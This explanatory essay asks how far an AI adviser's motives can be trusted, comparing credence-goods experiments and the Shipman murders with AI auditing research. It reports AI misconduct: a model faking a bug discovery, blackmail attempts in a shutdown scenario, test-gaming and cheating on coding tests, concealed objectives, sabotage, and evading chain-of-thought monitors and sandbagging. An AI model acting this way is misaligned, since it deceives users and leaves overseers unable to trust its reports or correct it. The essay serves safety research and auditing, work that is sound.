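Client agents made little use of what they could learn about individual experts. When they could recognise selfish experts but had no other protection, they kept coming back and earned 0.87 a round on average, although they could have earned 1.6 by staying away. People may behave similarly, since the students who played clients under the same conditions earned only 0.94.

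Erlei and Meub also report that reputation and verifiability raised total income in some markets and lowered it in others, but these income figures are less reliable than the undertreatment rates. For example, markets with selfish experts earned 15.2 a round without reputation and 9.8 with it. Neither honesty nor participation can explain the drop, because the experts gave everyone the cheap treatment in both cases and more clients traded in the markets with reputation. The incomes imply that about 69% of treated clients had small problems in the markets without reputation, compared with 47% in the markets with it, although the design gave each client an even chance of having a small problem. This difference would explain the drop, because the cheap treatment solves only small problems.

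### From a game to a real adviser

No other team seems to have repeated either study, and both models are now old. The wording of the game may also have encouraged cheating, because the instructions called the players "Player A" and "Player B", avoided moral language, and told each model to find a strategy. When GPT-5.1 had no stated objective in this game, it did not show the reluctance to cheat that many human sellers show without being asked. This does not mean that it would undertreat a patient who asked it about chest pain.

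The experts also diagnosed every problem correctly, so the studies could not test whether an AI expert would take care over a difficult diagnosis or be honest about its doubts. In *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (2024), the same two researchers had studied experts whose diagnostic skill varied, but those experts were people. Giving them the chance to buy an algorithmic aid did not affect their honesty.

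The models were also not superhuman. The researchers had assigned the problems themselves, so they could count every undertreatment. Nobody could count undertreatments this way in a superhuman adviser's real cases.

Telling clients what the AI expert was trying to achieve raised efficiency from about 52% to 74%, the most encouraging result. Erlei could tell them because he had allowed only a few objectives and knew which one was in the prompt. A developer could publish its system's prompt too, but training also shapes what a system pursues, and it may not be possible to confirm what that is.

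An experiment with bargaining agents shows how training can change a model's honesty. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, haggled over groceries such as rice and tinned tuna. In some rounds, only one side knew the other's limit price. Another model rated the better-informed side's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful). All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 meant "misleading but technically true". Misleading the other side brought no advantage, since the better-informed agent usually got the smaller share of the gains.

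People expect some bluffing when they haggle, so these scores are weak evidence about how the models would behave as advisers. The effect of further training is more relevant. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward agents only for profit, the agents got better deals and became less honest. A client who read only an agent's prompt could easily miss the drop in honesty.

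## Motives: assumed in people, inspected in AI systems

A patient who takes her doctor's motives for granted assumes that he wants ordinary things, such as money and respect, and that he grew up among people who taught him it is wrong to hurt patients. She assumes that he is not much cleverer than other doctors, so a colleague who looked closely could tell if something was wrong. She also assumes that he can harm only a limited number of people, because he treats them one at a time, and that he would lose a great deal if others turned against him, because he depends on them for his income and liberty.

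A patient has little evidence for most of this about her own doctor, but she has plenty about doctors in general. If one family doctor in 30,000 were a murderer, a patient who chose a doctor without investigating him would run a very small risk of choosing a murderer.

### Harold Shipman

The first two assumptions did not hold for Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered patients. He became a family doctor in 1974 and was extremely popular, especially with elderly people, according to the Gosport Independent Panel's *Unheeded warnings, the nurses’ concerns and their context*. He killed many of his victims in their homes with opiate injections.

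Most of the usual protections failed. In 1976 a court convicted Shipman of forging prescriptions to get an opioid for himself, but the medical regulator let him keep practising. He usually certified his victims' deaths himself. A cremation needed a second doctor's signature, but that doctor generally relied on Shipman's account of the death. The Shipman Inquiry concluded that death registration, cremation certificates and coroners had all failed to deter or detect him over 24 years.

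On 24 March 1998 another doctor, Linda Reynolds, whose practice was across the road, warned the coroner that an unusually high number of Shipman's patients were dying. The police inspector who investigated kept no written record and never asked about death rates at the surgery, according to The Independent's *Police made basic errors in Shipman case, inquiry told*. He also failed to discover Shipman's conviction. A medical adviser examined 14 patients' records, but Shipman had written many of the entries himself. The police dropped the case after four weeks, and Shipman killed three more women.

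The last was Kathleen Grundy, a former mayoress of Hyde. After she died that June, her daughter, a solicitor, discovered a will leaving everything to Shipman and recognised it as a forgery. The police exhumed the body and found a fatal dose of morphine. According to Crime+Investigation, they also found the typewriter he had used for the will at his home. In January 2000 a jury convicted him of 15 murders and of forging the will.

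The police caught him partly because the third assumption was true and he was no cleverer than the people investigating him. He used a drug that a laboratory could find in a body weeks later, and he forged the will badly. The forgery also gave people a motive they understood. Until then, only the total number of deaths had looked suspicious, since each death looked natural by itself.

The limit on his power also held, because he had to kill his patients one at a time. In some other jobs, one person can kill many people at once. In March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a Germanwings co-pilot, locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountainside, killing himself and 149 other people. Doctors had declared him unfit to work, but he had hidden this from the airline. Depending on society did not restrain him, because he intended to die.

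### Which assumptions hold for a superhuman AI

The third assumption fails for a superhuman AI, which is by definition more capable than its human peers. Reynolds knew how many deaths to expect, so she could see that too many of Shipman's patients were dying. A much more capable system with Shipman's aims could keep the number of deaths normal, and it would probably avoid mistakes like his forging a will on his own typewriter.

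The limit on harm would also be much weaker. A family doctor has a few thousand patients, while copies of one AI system could advise millions of people, and the copies would probably share the same goals. Suppose the system, like the doctors, had a 1 in 30,000 chance of being murderous. Each patient would face the same risk as with a human doctor, but if the system were murderous, every patient would be in danger at once. There might also be no equivalent of the independent doctor across the road. And nobody has a basis for applying the 1 in 30,000 figure to AI, because people have observed far fewer AI systems than doctors, and no superhuman one over a whole career.

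AI systems depend on people for now, because people run the power stations and make the chips. This dependence will weaken if machines take over that work.

It is much harder to say whether an AI system has ordinary wants and something like a conscience.

### Human motives or their appearance

Developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of human writing. Representing what a kind doctor cares about helps the model predict what the doctor would say in an unfamiliar situation. The later training that turns the model into an assistant may build on those representations, because that is easier than building new ones. If so, the assistant could come to care about roughly what the doctor cares about.

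But a model that learns from human writing also learns to write like a con artist. It may represent kindness the way an actor does, and give kind answers because training rewarded them. Shipman's patients also saw a caring doctor, so a kind manner does not show whether a model's motives are good.

Some evidence comes from inside the models, where researchers can list the words that a model's internal state makes it most disposed to say, immediately or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper on Anthropic's Claude models, describes a test in which a user mentioned taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. In the version of the model that had only learned to predict text, the top words included "pain" and "feels". In the finished version, they included "unsafe" and "dangerous" while the model was still reading the message, so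 the concern was present before it started writing its answer.

This supports the first view a little. But the paper also cites earlier research in which models represented an emotion the same way whether it belonged to the user, a fictional character or the assistant. Finding a representation of sympathy in a model therefore does not show that sympathy drives its behavior. In another test, the researchers made Claude Sonnet 4.5 begin its answer by choosing an option it had previously rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent internally, yet in 88% of cases the model then argued for the option.

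Human-like motives would not always be reassuring either, since a frightened junior employee might fake a discovery. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to find a bug in some software. When it failed to find one, it decided to plant a fake bug and report it as a discovery. The word "panic" appeared in its internal state as it changed its plan.

There is not yet enough evidence to choose between the two views. Even if the first is right, an AI system might resemble any of many kinds of people, but patients trust doctors because of long experience with doctors in particular. A developer who cannot rely on such experience has to examine the system itself.

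### Running one system hundreds of times

Developers can put an AI system through the same situation 180 times, with no memory of the earlier runs, to see whether it ever behaves badly, which a patient cannot do with her doctor.

Anthropic's researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 control of a fictional company's email. The model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that day. In 180 runs, 30 for each of six versions of the story, it never attempted blackmail, but in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. When the researchers repeated the runs while suppressing the parts of its internal state that corresponded to words such as "fake" and "fictional", it mentioned a test in only 3% of the 180 runs and attempted blackmail in 13.

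So the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the test. But in the large majority of the altered runs it still refused, often writing that blackmail was wrong. Interfering with a model's internal state may also change more than the researchers intend, so we cannot use the 13 attempts to estimate how often an unaltered model would blackmail someone in real life.

Developers can also compare versions of a system. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations with each. A human researcher who did not know which versions were which classified all five correctly within two hours.

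The automated auditor alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually marked the incriminating conversations correctly, but the evidence disappeared when it averaged and summarised thousands of conversations. In Shipman's case, the total number of deaths was more revealing than any single death, so an auditor has to look at both individual cases and totals. The auditing experiment was also fairly easy, since Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide.

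A developer who finds a bad tendency can try to train it away, which no patient can do to a doctor. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems devise training methods that significantly reduced ten measured problems, including deception and flattery. But Anthropic cautions that such measurements are only proxies for real misbehaviour, and that nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training. Training can also remove the visible signs of a motive without removing the motive.

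### A hidden objective, planted on purpose

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues planted a concealed motive in a model to test whether auditors could discover it. They worked with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku and *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training.

1. They trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate.
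2. They rewarded it for exploiting most of these biases, but not all.
3. They trained it to keep its objective secret.

The model later exploited some of the biases it had only read about. This suggests that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, rather than just a collection of odd habits.

Four teams then looked for anything worrying in the model, without knowing what Marks and colleagues had done. Three of them found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench*. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and training data, while the team that failed could only talk to it, as a customer would.

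This is encouraging for auditors with full access, but four teams are too few to establish a success rate. People also cannot play the game again once they know the answer, so in 2025 researchers had AI agents play it repeatedly, as Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

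The training data had made the search easier because it included documents describing the biases that the model was exploiting. A motive that arose by accident might leave no such documents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) later repeated the search without access to the training data, using a new tool that turns a model's internal states into sentences. Most audits with this tool still failed, but 12–15% found the motive, compared with less than 3% of audits with other tools.

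### How researchers read internal states

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, it has a long list of numbers, *h*, for every word or part of a word. After the last layer, a fixed table, *W*, converts the list into a score for each word in the model's vocabulary. The words with the highest scores are the most likely to come next.

The simplest way to inspect an earlier layer is to apply the same table to it:

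scores = W h

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that this method, called the *logit lens*, can reveal a candidate word before it reaches the model's output. It works poorly in early layers, where the numbers do not yet have the meaning they have in the final layer.

The method behind the Tylenol result, the *Jacobian lens*, corrects for this. The researchers measure how a small change in each number at one layer affects the numbers at the last layer, at that point in the text and later. They average the effects over 1,000 texts to get a second table, *J*. Leaving out a rescaling step, the scores become

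scores = W J h

The researchers tried this on the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. They asked it ordinary questions, such as "What is 17 times 23?", and looked at its internal state just before it answered. The words "reward" and "bias" were consistently among the top 25, but never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. The logit lens did not reveal them even in the model with the objective.

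They also followed another model through four stages of training. It had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Later safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still cheated on some programming work. When someone asked it for a routine program to check credit-card numbers, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared internally. Safety training had weakened these signs but did not remove them. The signs appeared only on programming questions, so an auditor who asked only about other subjects would have missed them.

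The tool that produces sentences, the *natural language autoencoder*, uses two extra copies of the model. The first describes an internal state in writing, and the second tries to reconstruct the state from that description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the state. The description can still be wrong. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text the model had read. Researchers can catch that mistake by looking at the text, but they have no such check when a description misstates a motive.

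### Why planted motives may be easier to find

*AuditBench* is a larger test of auditing. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of one model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. They had an AI agent investigate each version and make ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, and counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

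The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary conversation alone and in 58% with the best tool. That tool gave the model many fragments of plain text to continue, outside the usual conversation format, and did not read its internal states. When a model works outside that format, its output may include things it has learned to hide from users.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across the tools, it found 51% of the behaviours in models trained on documents about their own behaviour and then given simple training against confessing. It found only 22% in models trained on example conversations and then given training that specifically penalised confessions. In the second group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

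Nobody knows which of these groups a natural motive would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that planting a behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, whereas a natural motive might be spread more widely. The people who test the tools also know what they planted. Anthropic's researchers counted "reward" and "bias" because they knew the hidden objective, and an auditor who had only the top 25 words might have focused on other words.

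Planting a motive can also make it harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) showed that crude training often damages a model's general abilities as well as installing the behaviour. Among 19 small models with planted quirks, the logit lens worked better on the less damaged ones, and its success correlated with the model's general knowledge at 0.76. Results from planted motives could therefore overstate how well one tool works and understate how well another does.

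### When written reasoning becomes less revealing

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this *chain of thought* for signs of bad intentions. Reading it takes less work than interpreting the system's internal states, and the text is easier to understand. The method works only if the system writes down the reasoning that shapes its answer.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that this check was weaker for GPT-6 Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI's testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and stressed that most of these results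 came from tests where people had asked it to evade monitoring.

The same report described Astra as better behaved than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The improvement may well be real, but if the monitors relied partly on written reasoning, some of the drop could have occurred because Astra's reasoning revealed less. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

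Future designs may make AI reasoning harder to inspect. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a *looped transformer*, which passes information through the same layers several times and so can do more of its reasoning before producing any text. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

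Inspecting a model's internal states might reveal what its written reasoning leaves out, but inspection can miss things too. The Jacobian lens finds only ideas that match a single word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary, although researchers are working on extensions. Its developers also warn that a well-practised kind of misbehaviour might become automatic and bypass the part of the model that the lens can read.

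Developers could also make this evidence less reliable by training on it. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers trained a model to give ethical answers whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" became prominent in its internal states. Suppressing those states removed most of the improvement, so they were connected to the model's behaviour. Still, an auditor who found "honest" inside such a model would have to remember that training had put it there. If developers rewarded models for innocent-looking internal states, some models might learn to produce those states while keeping the same aims.

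### Recognising a motive without predicting an action

None of these checks requires anyone to predict what the system will do. The researcher who identified the three saboteurs did not know beforehand which files they would damage, just as Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves. Finding "reward" inside the model that Marks and colleagues had trained did not require knowing how the model would answer the next question, or even what 17 times 23 is.

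They knew what its goal looked like, though, because they had written it into the code. Nobody writes a language model's goals into code, so an auditor has to recognise a bad motive from indirect signs. The agent in *AuditBench* sometimes had the right evidence and misread it. For example, one of the models faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests checked for. A tool showed that the model's internal state contained many concepts from programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

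This problem may get worse with superhuman systems. The words "fraud" and "secretly" are useful warnings because people have long experience of fraud and secrecy. A superhuman system might have an aim that people have no word for. A tool that translates its internal states into human vocabulary would then return the nearest words, which could sound harmless. Auditors could learn to recognise more kinds of bad motive by studying confirmed examples, but most of the examples they have so far are ones that researchers planted.
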